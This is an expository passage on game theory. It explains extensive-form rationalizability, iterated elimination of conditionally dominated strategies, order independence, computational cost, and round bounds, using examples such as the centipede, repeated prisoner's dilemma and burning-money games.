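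A second game between Isa and Joe, in which both always receive the same payoff, illustrates the difference. Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to quit or continue. If he quits, they each get 6 after Left and slightly more than 6 after Right. If he continues, Isa sees this and can stop, which pays 2 after Left and 4 after Right, or pass the move to Joe. Joe then chooses between *l* and *r* without knowing whether she went Left or Right. After Left, *l* pays 5 and *r* pays 0. After Right, *l* pays 0 and *r* pays 8.

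Suppose Isa is certain that Joe will quit, but he continues. She learns the same thing about him whether she went Left or Right. The weakest rule still allows her to expect *l* if she went Left and *r* if she went Right, because neither information set follows the other. Both stricter rules forbid this.

The solution is the same in every case. Round one removes Joe's plan to continue and then choose *l*, because it gives him at most 5 and quitting gives him at least 6. In round two, Isa must believe that Joe will either quit or continue and choose *r*. Her only strategy that is optimal throughout is to go Right and then pass. Even if she is certain at first that he will quit, she must expect *r* once he has continued, and passing then gives her 8, while stopping gives her 4. In round three, Joe expects 8 from continuing and choosing *r*, which is better than quitting. Isa's beliefs after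 going Left do not matter, because the strategy being tested does not go Left.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that the three rules leave the same strategies after every round in all finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves. This is because, for any two information sets that the same strategy can reach, either one follows the other or they result from incompatible moves by the opponents. In the first case the weakest rule already connects the beliefs, and in the second there is nothing to connect. Battigalli and colleagues also show that it makes no difference whether players hold beliefs only when they have a choice to make or also while others move. I would therefore not worry much about which updating rule a paper adopts, at least for this concept.

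### Pearce's original procedure

Battigalli restricts beliefs and looks afresh at all strategies in each round. Pearce's procedure deletes strategies and never looks at them again. In Battigalli's restatement of it, the procedure starts from Pᵢ(0), the set of all strategies of player *i*. A strategy *s* belongs to Pᵢ(n) if it belongs to Pᵢ(n − 1) and there is a conditional belief system such that, at every information set *h* that both *s* and some combination in P₋ᵢ(n − 1) reach,

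- the belief at *h* gives probability 1 to P₋ᵢ(n − 1), and
- *s* does at least as well at *h* as it would if the player switched, from *h* onwards, to the behaviour of any other strategy in Pᵢ(n − 1).

(Pearce's own wording considers a switch only if the resulting strategy is itself among the survivors. Battigalli reports that this makes no difference.)

Pearce's test is easier to pass in two respects. First, it compares a strategy only with the player's other surviving strategies, whereas Battigalli's version requires it to do at least as well as every strategy that reaches *h*. Second, Pearce's test ignores any information set that the opponents' latest surviving strategies do not reach, whereas Battigalli's version uses the survivors of an earlier round there. In round four of the guessing game, Pearce's procedure places no condition on Dan because Cora's only surviving strategy is to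 stop. Guessing Y stays out only because round two deleted it. In Battigalli's version, guessing Y is again a candidate in round four and fails again, because Dan must still believe that Cora wrote X.

Battigalli's first theorem states that the two versions agree in every round, that is, Rᵢ(n) = Pᵢ(n) for every player *i* and every *n*. The proof is by induction. If the versions agree up to round *n* − 1, then any strategy that passes Battigalli's test in round *n* also passes Pearce's, since Pearce's conditions are weaker.

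A strategy *s* that passes Pearce's test in round *n* has a belief system from that round and, because it also survived round *n* − 1, another from round *n* − 1. We can combine the two by using the newer beliefs wherever the opponents' survivors from round *n* − 1 can reach, and the older beliefs everywhere else. The combined system still obeys Bayes' rule, because play can pass from the region of newer beliefs to the region of older ones only through a move to which the newer beliefs gave probability zero, and the rule does not apply to such moves. It also satisfies condition (a) of Battigalli's definition.

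Pearce's test compares *s* only with survivors, but no strategy deleted in an earlier round does better against the combined beliefs. To prove this, we can work backwards from the player's last information sets and construct a strategy *t* that is optimal at every information set under these beliefs. By Battigalli's definition, *t* belongs to Rᵢ(n), and therefore also to Rᵢ(n − 1), which is the same set as Pᵢ(n − 1). So *t* is one of the survivors with which Pearce's test compares *s*. Since *s* does at least as well as *t*, and nothing does better than *t*, *s* is optimal too.

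The theorem answers the charge that Pearce's concept is inconsistent. Critics had objected that deletion seems to require players to keep believing in each other's rationality at information sets that rational players never reach. In the version with beliefs, players at such an information set hold only the strongest hypothesis that fits what they have seen, so they never have to believe anything that play has already refuted. One can still doubt that real people would revise their beliefs in this way.

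### Why something always survives

In a finite game, extensive-form rationalizability never eliminates all of a player's strategies. Suppose that every player still has at least one strategy after round *n* − 1. To find a strategy that survives round *n*, we first construct a belief system that satisfies condition (a). The player starts with any belief over the opponents' strategies that survived round *n* − 1 and updates it by Bayes' rule until play contradicts it. At an information set that contradicts it, the player adopts any belief over the opponents' strategies that reach this information set and survived as many rounds as possible, then continues updating from there. This satisfies condition (a) because if an earlier round's survivors can reach a later information set, they can also reach every information set on the way to it. A belief chosen earlier is therefore always at least as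 restrictive as the later information set requires.

We then construct the strategy by working backwards. We choose the best action at each of the player's last information sets, then, given those choices, the best action at the information sets just before them, and so on to the beginning. Because the beliefs obey Bayes' rule, this strategy is optimal at every information set, so every player has at least one strategy left after round *n*. Without Bayes' rule, the construction could fail. In Isa's game, for example, she first expects the good ending and then stops expecting it, so no strategy is a best reply at both of her moves.

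As in the normal form, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, at the first round that removes nothing for any player.

### Three or more players

A player with more than one opponent may or may not treat the opponents' choices as independent. Battigalli defines a version of the concept for each case, and his theorem about Pearce's procedure covers both. In games of perfect information, the two versions leave the same strategies in every round. In other games they can differ, as they do for Carol and her combined bet.

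Bernheim's case for independence faces an additional difficulty in game trees. Suppose Carol initially thinks that two opponents choose independently, then learns that at least one of them has moved against her, but not which. Her updated belief is correlated, since evidence that one did not move against her would make it more likely that the other did. Battigalli also warns that requiring an uncorrelated conjecture at every information set does not properly capture the idea that the opponents act independently.

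In games with more than two players, the definition also links a player's beliefs about different opponents. Each element of R₋ᵢ(k) combines one surviving strategy for each opponent. If a single opponent makes a move that none of their round-*k* strategies allows, no combination in R₋ᵢ(k) reaches the information set that follows, and the belief there falls back to an earlier round for all the opponents at once. Brandenburger and colleagues analyse two-player games, and they note that extending their results to more players requires, among other assumptions, that a player who sees one opponent behave irrationally be willing to consider that the others may be irrational too. This assumption is debatable, since one player's irrational move is not an obvious reason to doubt the rationality of the others.

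## Computing the solution by conditional dominance, and why the order matters

In both Pearce's and Battigalli's versions of extensive-form rationalizability, a strategy passes if some belief system justifies it, so showing that it fails means ruling out infinitely many belief systems. In the normal form, Pearce's theorem replaces the search for beliefs with a test for strict dominance. Shimoji and Watson (1998), in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, proved the counterpart for game trees. Repeatedly removing conditionally dominated strategies, with every possible removal made in each round, leaves exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies.

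### Conditional dominance

A strategy *s* is conditionally dominated if, at some information set *h* that it reaches, the same player has another pure or mixed strategy that also reaches *h* and gives a higher payoff against every remaining combination of opponents' strategies that reaches *h*. There must be at least one such combination, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

In the entry game, fighting and accommodating both give the incumbent 2 if the entrant stays out, so neither strictly dominates the other in the full table. But only entering reaches the incumbent's information set, and there accommodating gives the incumbent 1 while fighting gives it −1, so fighting is conditionally dominated. In the envelope version, the incumbent writes its instruction without knowing whether the entrant has entered. Both of the entrant's strategies reach that information set, so the comparison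 covers the whole table and fighting survives.

The tree therefore matters only because it determines which parts of the table to compare. Schipper (2011), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, calls such a part a normal-form information set. He notes that Shimoji and Watson also studied a test that uses every part of the table that could be an information set in some tree that produces the same table. That test needs no particular tree, and it also deletes fighting in the envelope game, even though fighting is rationalizable there.

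We can test each information set separately, even though the definition requires one belief system to justify a strategy everywhere. In round one, if something dominates *s* at *h*, no belief makes *s* a best reply there, so *s* fails. If nothing dominates *s* at any information set it reaches, then Pearce's theorem, applied to each part of the table in turn, gives a belief at each of these information sets that makes *s* a best reply there. These beliefs may not fit together under Bayes' rule, but we do not need all of them. We can build one belief system by starting with the belief that justifies *s* at the player's earliest information set, updating it for as long as possible, and switching to another justifying belief only where play has contradicted the current one.

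If *s* is a best reply at one information set, it remains a best reply after the player updates their belief at a later information set *h* that had positive probability under the earlier belief. Otherwise, the player could follow *s* until *h* and then switch to a better strategy, and this plan would have beaten *s* at the earlier information set.

### The algorithm

Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, sets out the procedure in a form that one can carry out by hand. It uses a decision problem for each information set, which is a list of the player's strategies that reach the set and the opponents' combinations that reach it. The steps are:

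1. Write down the full decision problem at every information set.
2. In each decision problem, test every strategy of the player who moves there. Mark it if a pure or mixed strategy from the same list does strictly better against all the opponents' combinations on the list.
3. Delete the marked strategies from every decision problem in which they appear, including those at earlier and later information sets.
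4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the smaller decision problems until no test marks anything.

When a deletion leaves a decision problem with no strategies for one of the players, Perea's rule is to delete nothing more from that problem. Without such a rule the procedure would break down, because any strategy trivially does better than any other against every member of an empty list.

In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, the procedure deletes In-D in round one, R in round two and Out in round three, just as the version with beliefs does.

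Forward induction enters at step 3. Ann compares In-D with Out at the start of the game, but deleting In-D also changes the list that Bob uses later. Perea compares this with a procedure for backward-induction reasoning, in which deletions apply only at the same information set and at earlier ones. Under that procedure, Bob's list would still contain In-D.

### Perea's game

How much is removed in each round can change the answer, as a game from Perea's paper illustrates. Player 1 can choose b, which ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0, or a. After a, player 1 chooses between c and d while player 2 chooses between e, f and g, neither seeing the other's choice. In the table, player 2's choices are the rows, and player 1's payoff comes first:

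| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **f** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **g** | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Player 1 has three strategies: b, ac and ad. We first remove everything we can in each round. In round one, b dominates ac at the start of the game, because ac never yields more than 2. The strategy ad survives because it yields 4 against g. At player 2's information set, e always gives player 2 more than g, so we remove g too. In round two, ad yields 1 against both remaining replies, e and f, so b dominates it and we remove ad. In the same round, we also remove e, because ad is the only strategy left at the start of the round that plays a, and against ad, f gives player 2 a payoff of 2 while e gives 1. The procedure ends with b and f.

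Chen and Micali also work through an order that deletes one strategy at a time, starting with g and keeping ac for the moment. Once g is deleted, ac gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and ad gives 1 against every remaining strategy of player 2, so ac dominates ad at player 1's second information set and ad is deleted. Player 2 can then explain a only by ac. Against ac, e gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and f gives 1, so f is deleted. Finally, b dominates ac. This order takes four rounds and ends with b and e.

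Each deletion in the slower order is valid when it is made. But b dominates ac from the start, and because the slower order doesn't delete ac right away, ac becomes player 2's explanation of why player 1 gave up a sure 3. Deleting every conditionally dominated strategy in each round leaves player 2 with a more sensible explanation, that player 1 hoped for 4 and means to play d. Only this order yields the extensive-form rationalizable strategies, since their definition requires it.

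Another order of deletion keeps both of player 2's replies, e and f. Once we delete g, b dominates both ac and ad, and we can delete them together. None of player 1's remaining strategies then reaches player 2's information set, so no later test can distinguish e from f.

| Order of removal | Deleted in each round | Left for player 1 | Left for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything possible | ac and g; ad and e | b | f |
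| One strategy at a time | g; ad; f; ac | b | e |
| g, then both plans to play a | g; ac and ad | b | e, f |

This cannot happen with strict dominance in a table, where a dominated strategy stays dominated when opponents' strategies are deleted, but in a tree such deletions can end the dominance. Only ad makes f a better reply than e, so if ad is deleted before e, there is no longer a reason to delete e.

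### Different strategies, the same paths

In all three orders player 1 takes b and the game ends at once. Chen and Micali proved that in finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, all orders of removing conditionally dominated strategies lead to the same set of paths, as long as each continues until nothing more can be removed. The surviving strategies themselves may differ so much that some player has none in common between two orders.

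Their theorem is a little stronger. Two of a player's surviving strategies belong to the same class if they lead to the same path against every surviving combination of the opponents' strategies. Each player's classes under one order match one to one with that player's classes under the other, and strategies from corresponding classes lead to the same end point. In Perea's game, player 2 has a single class under every order, which contains e, f, or both, depending on the order.

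The players do not even have to use the same order. Chen and Micali give a game in which player 1 can end play with a payoff of 3 or pass to player 2. Player 2 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2, or pass to player 3. Player 3's good move gives player 3 a payoff of 2 and player 1 a payoff of 1, while the bad move gives player 3 a payoff of 1 and player 1 a payoff of 4. Player 2 gets 1 from either. One order deletes player 3's bad move and then player 1's plan to pass, so both of player 2's actions survive. Another order deletes player 2's plan to pass and then player 1's, so both of player 3's moves survive. No single order leaves both player 2's plan to pass and player 3's bad move, the pair that would make passing worthwhile for player 1. If each player reasons in a different order, both can survive, but player 1 still ends the game immediately. Chen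 and Micali show that such mixtures always yield the same paths as a single order.

An earlier proof by Shimoji (2004) covered only games without relevant ties. Chen and Micali's theorem allows ties, and it shows that extensive-form rationalizability is less arbitrary than its dependence on rounds suggests. Anyone who cares only about the outcome can delete strategies in any convenient order. In some games, backward induction is one such order.

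What a player would do after an unexpected move is more sensitive to the order of elimination. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2025) gives an example in which a sender, who privately knows whether their type is x, y or z, sends message ℓ or r to a receiver, who then responds. Type x never gains from r, so a receiver who sees r rules out x and drops the one response that is best against x. Type y then has nothing to gain from r either, so the receiver attributes r to type z and chooses the response c. Type z then gives up r as well, and all three types send ℓ.

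Now suppose everyone knows that the receiver is certain at the outset that the sender is of type z. This restricts the receiver's responses in round one, and type z drops r before type y does. The receiver then attributes r to type y and chooses d instead of c. All types are still predicted to send ℓ, and the receiver's possible responses to ℓ narrow from two to one. Battigalli and Catonini prove that adding such restrictions on initial beliefs about types never adds a path. It can, however, replace one off-path response with another, as it does here.

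### Distinguishable dominance

To prove their theorem, Chen and Micali replace conditional dominance with a notion that is easier to handle. Conditional dominance is hard to work with because two strategies can dominate each other. Suppose player 1 goes Left or Right and player 2 sees this. After Left, player 2 chooses between c, with payoffs (1, 2), and d, with payoffs (2, 1), where player 1's payoff is listed first. After Right, player 2 chooses between e, with payoffs (3, 0), and f, with payoffs (0, 3). If player 2 has only the strategies ce and df left, ce gives player 2 more after Left and df gives player 2 more after Right, so each dominates the other at one information set.

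If we delete ce, player 1 expects 2 from Left and 0 from Right and goes Left. If we delete df, player 1 expects 1 from Left and 3 from Right and goes Right. The two orders lead to different paths. This does not contradict the theorem, because no sequence of deletions from the full game leads to this situation. The full game also contains cf, which makes the better choice after either move and is never deleted. But a proof using conditional dominance must account for which sets of strategies deletion can produce.

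Distinguishable dominance compares two strategies wherever they lead to different paths. An opponents' combination distinguishes *s* from *t* if *s* and *t* lead to different paths against it. The strategy *t*, which may be mixed, distinguishably dominates *s* if

- at least one remaining combination of opponents' strategies distinguishes them, and
- *t* gives the player a strictly higher payoff than *s* against every remaining combination that distinguishes them.

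In the example with Left and Right, both of player 1's moves distinguish ce from df, and each strategy is better after one of them, so neither dominates the other. In the entry game, only going in distinguishes fighting from accommodating, and accommodating gives a higher payoff there, so it distinguishably dominates fighting even though the two tie when the entrant stays out. Distinguishable dominance is still more demanding than weak dominance, because a tie in the player's payoff at different end points prevents distinguishable dominance but not weak dominance.

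Chen and Micali then show that, starting from the full game, the two notions allow the same orders of removal. Suppose *t* dominates *s* at the information set *h*. Consider the strategy that copies *t* from *h* onwards and *s* everywhere else. It leads to a different path from *s* only if play reaches *h*, where it gives a higher payoff, so it distinguishably dominates *s*. In later rounds this strategy may already have been removed, but whatever dominated it does at least as well against the opponents' remaining strategies and can take its place.

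### The diamond property

The rest of the proof uses the diamond property, a tool from the theory of rewriting systems, which goes back to work by Church and Rosser in 1936. A step-by-step process has this property if, whenever one step leads from X to Y and another leads from X to Z, there is some W that can be reached in a single step from Y and in a single step from Z. Applying the property repeatedly shows that any two sequences of steps from the same starting point can be extended until they meet. If the process must also stop, it always stops at the same result from a given starting point.

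Deletion of distinguishably dominated strategies does not have this property. In Perea's game, b, ac, e and f remain after g and ad have been deleted. If we delete f next, we can then delete ac, which leaves b and e. If we delete ac first, b, e and f remain, and we can delete nothing more because no remaining strategy of player 1 distinguishes e from f. The two orders therefore end in different sets.

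Chen and Micali close the diamond by allowing two more kinds of step. One can delete a strategy that leads to the same path as another remaining strategy whatever the opponents do, or swap a strategy for one that is equivalent in this sense. In the example, one can now delete f because it duplicates e. Neither kind of step changes the set of paths. Chen and Micali check case by case that every diamond closes with these steps if strategies are deleted one at a time. They also show that a round that deletes several strategies can be broken down into single deletions.

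When two orders of removal have been completed, further steps lead from both results to a common set, by the diamond property. Neither result contains a dominated strategy, so these steps can only be swaps or deletions of duplicates. Both results therefore have the same paths as the common set and as each other.

Perea later gave another proof of order independence in *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome*. The paper treats each round of elimination as an operator applied to sets of strategies and shows that the operator satisfies a mild form of monotonicity, so every order of elimination gives the same outcomes.

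### What the computation costs

Testing whether anything dominates a strategy *s* at an information set *h* is a linear programming problem, meaning that one maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let t₁, …, tₘ be the player's other remaining strategies that reach *h*. The program looks for weights w₁, …, wₘ and a margin ε that

maximize ε subject to Σⱼ wⱼ · Uᵢ(tⱼ, o) − Uᵢ(s, o) ≥ ε for every remaining combination *o* that reaches *h*,

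where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If the largest possible ε is positive, the mixture with these weights dominates *s*. Otherwise *s* passes the test at *h*.

One round needs at most one such program for each strategy at each information set it reaches. Every round but the last deletes at least one strategy, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the total number of strategies. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the table. Linear programs can also find justifying beliefs, but Schipper points out that this takes more computation when there are more than two players. A belief needs a weight for every combination of the opponents' strategies, while a dominating mixture needs weights only for the player's own strategies.

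The programs also need payoffs that reflect the players' attitudes to risk, because they average payoffs over the strategies in a mixture. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) gives a variant of the procedure that needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes.

The main obstacle is the size of the table. Suppose an opponent makes one of 20 moves and a player who sees the move answers yes or no. The tree has 61 positions, but the player has 2²⁰ (over a million) strategies, because a strategy must specify an answer to each of the 20 moves. In general, the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the number of information sets, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may be impractically slow relative to the size of the tree.

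For tables, the complexity of iterated dominance is well understood. *The computational complexity of iterated elimination of dominated strategies* (Pauly, 2016) studies whether a given strategy in a two-player table can be eliminated when only pure strategies may dominate. For strict dominance the problem is P-complete, even with only three different payoff values. It can be solved in polynomial time, but using many processors probably can't speed it up much, because each round depends on the one before. For weak dominance the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Much of the difference comes from the order of elimination, because any order works for strict dominance, while for weak dominance one may have to search for an order that eliminates the strategy.

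Pauly's results do not settle how hard it is to compute extensive-form rationalizability from a tree, but Chen and Micali's theorem means there is no need to search over elimination orders. Removing every conditionally dominated strategy in each round leaves the extensive-form rationalizable strategies, and any other order of elimination leads to the same paths of play.

### Removing actions directly from the tree

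One way to avoid the table is to delete actions instead of strategies. Deleting an action cuts off a branch of the tree, whereas deleting a strategy often leaves the tree as large as before, since other strategies still use each of its actions. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls an action at an information set strictly dominated if some lottery over the other actions there does better for every way of playing that reaches the information set, holding the player's choices at all other information sets fixed.

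The lottery has to beat the action against every strategy of the opponent, and there may be exponentially many strategies. Ganzfried avoids listing them by describing the opponent's behaviour through sequences of actions in the tree, whose number grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Finding the opponent strategy least favourable to the lottery is then a small linear program. Linear programming duality allows this program to be merged with the search for the lottery, which gives one program of polynomial size for each action. The method works for two-player games with perfect recall, including those with chance moves, at any information set after which the acting player has no further decision to make. Within these limits, repeatedly removing dominated actions also takes polynomial time.

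Ganzfried tested the method on a simplified form of two-player poker, in which player 1 either bets everything or folds and player 2 then calls or folds. Each player has 169 strategically different starting hands, and so 2¹⁶⁹ strategies. When each player started with eight times the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets), one round of removal settled the decision for 85 of player 1's hands and 96 of player 2's, and a second round settled no more. With five big blinds, removal went on for four rounds and left 45 hands undecided for player 1 and 40 for player 2. With three big blinds, three rounds left two hands undecided for player 1 and one for player 2.

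Removing actions is weaker than removing strategies, however. In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, it eliminates nothing. Going in is not a dominated action for Ann, since it can lead to 4, and once she is in, D is not dominated by U, since it is better against R. In-D is a bad plan because it combines giving up 3 with then choosing D. A method that removes one action at a time cannot delete that combination, so it does not capture the forward-induction argument.

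In Perea's game the definition deletes actions in the slower order, removing g, then d, then f, and finally a. This leaves player 2 with e instead of the extensive-form rationalizable f, but player 1 still chooses b. Deleting a strictly dominated action amounts to deleting every strategy that reaches its information set and uses it there, and each of these strategies is conditionally dominated. So, by Chen and Micali's theorem, one can delete strictly dominated actions from a finite game with perfect recall and no chance moves, run the full procedure on the smaller tree, and still find the right paths, though the replies to unexpected moves may be wrong.

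Ganzfried's paper leaves open how hard it is to find dominated actions when the acting player moves again later, or when there are more than two players. The first case arises in most longer dynamic games.

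## How many rounds of elimination are needed

Extensive-form rationalizability stops at the first round that removes nothing, so only the earlier rounds count. The count is the same with beliefs as with conditional dominance. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) points out that, by Shimoji and Watson's theorem, the two versions agree after every round, not only at the end. The battle of the sexes with an outside option took three rounds and Perea's game took two.

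### The general bound

Each round that counts removes at least one strategy, and every player keeps at least one to the end. If *n* players have |S₁|, …, |Sₙ| strategies, the procedure therefore takes at most

|S₁| + … + |Sₙ| − n

rounds, which is the number of strategies minus the number of players.

With two players, the bound can be tighter. What a player may believe in a given round depends only on which of the opponent's strategies survived the earlier rounds. If the opponent lost no strategies in round *k*, the player faces the same restrictions in round *k* + 1 as in round *k*, and so loses none in round *k* + 1. If a player loses a strategy in the last round, then, the opponent must have lost one in the round before, the player one in the round before that, and so on back to round one. In a six-round procedure, each player must therefore lose strategies in at least three rounds.

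A player with *m* strategies can lose strategies in at most *m* − 1 rounds. Elimination takes at most 2*m* − 1 rounds if the other player has more than *m* strategies, and at most 2*m* − 2 if the other player also has *m*. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) gives the same maximum for normal-form games.

Brandenburger and colleagues study a looser procedure in which players may share a background assumption, for example that Bob is known to be tough. Unlike extensive-form rationalizability, this procedure can remove nothing in one round and still remove strategies in a later one. In a two-by-two game where the players only want to match each other's choice, it can remove nothing for any number of rounds and then remove a strategy. They found that its overall predictions still stop changing after a certain number of rounds, again 2m − 1 or 2m − 2.

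### The centipede game: one round for each move

The centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981, reaches the maximum. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but a player who continues gets less than before if the other then stops immediately. Here is a version with four moves, using payoffs that fit the general formula in Brandenburger and colleagues' paper:

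| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 4 |

Each player has three strategies. Ann can stop at move 1, stop at move 3 or never stop, and Bob can stop at move 2, stop at move 4 or never stop.

Round one removes only Bob's plan never to stop, because at move 4 he gets 5 from stopping and 4 from continuing. In round two, Ann must believe at move 3 that Bob will stop at move 4, which would give her 2. Stopping gives her 3, so this round removes her plan never to stop. In round three, Bob must believe at move 2 that Ann will stop at move 3. Continuing would give him 2 and stopping gives him 3, so this round removes his plan to wait until move 4. In round four, Ann expects 0 from continuing at move 1, so she stops and takes 1.

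Each round removed one strategy, so it took four rounds to reduce the six strategies to one per player. Brandenburger and colleagues show that a centipede with three or more moves takes as many rounds as it has moves. The table procedure removes nothing from the four-move game, because all of Bob's strategies are best replies if he is certain that Ann will stop at move 1, and each of Ann's strategies is the best reply to one of Bob's.

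The number of rounds can also be infinite. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, describe a game in which player 2 first names any even number, and the two players then play a centipede game of that length. Each centipede game takes as many rounds as it has moves, and there is no longest one, so no finite number of rounds is enough. Apt and Simon eliminate weakly dominated strategies, and the elimination must continue even after an infinite sequence of rounds.

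A game with as many moves as the centipede above can take fewer rounds. Chen and Micali discuss an example by Reny that also has four alternating moves. Stopping at moves 1 to 4 gives the payoffs (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and never stopping gives (3, 0). Round one removes player 1's plan to continue and then stop at move 3, because it gives at most 1 and stopping at once gives 2. It also removes player 2's plan never to stop.

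In round two, player 1 stops at once, because the only remaining reason to continue is the hope of reaching the final payoff of 3, and player 2 will no longer allow that. At move 2, player 2 must believe that player 1 intends never to stop, and therefore prefers waiting for a payoff of 2 at move 4 to taking 1 immediately. The procedure then ends. Eliminating backwards through the tree one move at a time takes four rounds to reach the same path.

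### The repeated prisoner's dilemma: one round for each period

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose they play this game *T* times, see each other's choice after every period, and each player's payoffs are summed over the periods. The tree procedure takes exactly *T* rounds.

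Round one removes every strategy that cooperates in the last period in any situation the strategy can reach, because defecting there yields 1 more whatever the other player does. It removes nothing else, because a player can justify any plan that always defects in the last period, whatever it does earlier. The player can believe that the other player will cooperate as long as the player follows the plan, and will defect for the rest of the game after any departure from it. Departing then gains at most 1 in the current period and loses at least 2 in the next, when the best reply to a defector yields only 1 and the plan would have yielded at least 3. If the other player does something unexpected, the player can form the same belief again for the remaining periods.

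In round two, each player must believe that the other will defect in the last period whatever happens. No history before that period contradicts this belief, because the surviving strategies can still do anything in the earlier periods. Round two therefore removes cooperation in period *T* − 1, since it cannot earn a reward. Cooperation in earlier periods survives for the same reason as in round one, except that the other player's rewards now end one period sooner. Each further round removes cooperation from one more period, and round *T* removes it from period 1. Brandenburger and colleagues describe this sequence for three periods and a general class of payoffs.

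The general bound is of little use in this game. A strategy names one action for the first period, two for the second (one for each thing the opponent may have done) and four for the third. With three periods, that makes seven choices between two actions, so each player has 2⁷ = 128 strategies. The bound is 254 rounds, but the procedure takes three. Each player has 8 strategies left after round one, 2 after round two and 1 after round three. With ten periods, each player has 2¹⁰²³ strategies and the procedure takes ten rounds. The procedure is this fast because each round removes cooperation in every situation that can arise in a given period.

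### Burning money

Forward induction can also require many rounds in a short game. In the burning-money game, player 1 first decides whether to burn 1 unit of their own payoff, and player 2 sees this choice. They then play a battle of the sexes, in which player 1 chooses U or D while player 2 chooses L or R. The payoffs are (3, 1) for U and L, (1, 3) for D and R, and (0, 0) otherwise, and player 1 gets 1 less if they burned the unit.

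A strategy for player 2 specifies a reply for each case. In the table below, LR means that player 2 plays L if player 1 keeps the unit and R if player 1 burns it.

| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep, U** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep, D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Burn, U** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Burn, D** | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Round one removes only "burn, D". "Keep, D" pays more than "burn, D" against every strategy of player 2 except LR, where both pay 0, and against LR "keep, U" pays 3. So whatever player 1 believes, one of the two plans to keep the unit is better than "burn, D". None of player 2's strategies are removed in this round, because player 2 may hold any belief about player 1 and can therefore justify either reply, whether player 1 burns or keeps the unit.

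In round two, if player 1 burns, player 2 must believe that player 1 will choose U, because "burn, U" is player 1's only surviving strategy that includes burning. Player 2 must therefore reply with L, which eliminates LR and RR, the strategies in which player 2 replies to burning with R.

In round three, player 1 knows that burning and then choosing U guarantees a payoff of 2. This eliminates "Keep, D", which yields at most 1. "Keep, U" survives because it yields 3 if player 2 replies L.

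In round four, player 2 must believe that a player 1 who kept the unit will choose U, because "keep, D" has been eliminated. This eliminates RL, so only LL remains.

In round five, player 1 gets 3 from "keep, U" and 2 from "burn, U", so burning goes.

In round four, player 2 reasons that if player 1 kept the unit, player 1 gave up a certain payoff of 2 and must be aiming for more. Player 1 therefore keeps the unit and gets 3, and player 2 gets 1. Player 1 benefits from the option to burn the unit without ever using it.

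The normal-form procedure stops after one round. It also removes "burn, D", but it removes none of player 2's strategies, because LL and LR are both best replies if player 2 is certain of "keep, U", and RL and RR are both best replies if player 2 is certain of "keep, D". Since all four of player 2's strategies remain, no more of player 1's are removed, and player 1 is left with three.

Guarino credits Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) with discovering how powerful forward induction is in games of this kind. He proved that it still selects a unique outcome in money-burning games when the players know only how the others rank the outcomes. This result is plausible because the round-one argument above never averages payoffs, so it holds whatever player 1's attitude to risk.

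The number of rounds depends heavily on how much player 1 can burn. If the amount is *c* instead of 1, repeating the calculation gives:

| Amount burned | Rounds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0 | Every strategy |
| More than 1/4 but less than 2 | 5 | "Keep, U" and LL |
| From 2 to 9/4 | 2 | All but "burn, D" for player 1; LL and RL for player 2 |
| More than 9/4 | 1 | Both plans to keep the unit; every strategy of player 2 |

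The first threshold is *c* = 1/4. A lottery that chooses "keep, U" with probability 1/4 and "keep, D" with probability 3/4 gives player 1 an average of 3/4 whatever player 2 does. "Burn, D" gives at most 1 − *c*, so it is eliminated in round one only if *c* exceeds 1/4. Otherwise, player 2 can infer nothing from burning about what player 1 will do next, and no later round eliminates anything. When *c* is 2 or more, "burn, U" no longer guarantees more than 1, so "keep, D" survives round three. When *c* is above 9/4, "burn, U" gives less than the lottery and is also eliminated in round one.

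### When the tree takes fewer rounds than the table

The tree procedure can also take fewer rounds. Suppose player 1 chooses between b, which ends the game with payoffs (0, 0), and a, after which player 2 chooses between c, with payoffs (1, 1), and d, with payoffs (2, 2). On the tree, round one removes both b, which gives player 1 less than a against either reply, and c, which gives player 2 less than d once player 1 has chosen a. In the table, round one removes only b, because c and d give player 2 the same payoff if player 1 chooses b. With b gone, c always gives player 2 less than d, so round two removes it, leaving a and d, the same result as on the tree.

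Every strategy that survives a given number of rounds of extensive-form elimination also survives that many rounds of normal-form elimination. This is because a strategy that is a best reply at every information set it reaches is also a best reply, before play begins, to some belief about the opponents' surviving strategies. Extensive-form elimination can therefore take more rounds only if it ends with fewer strategies, as in the burning-money game.

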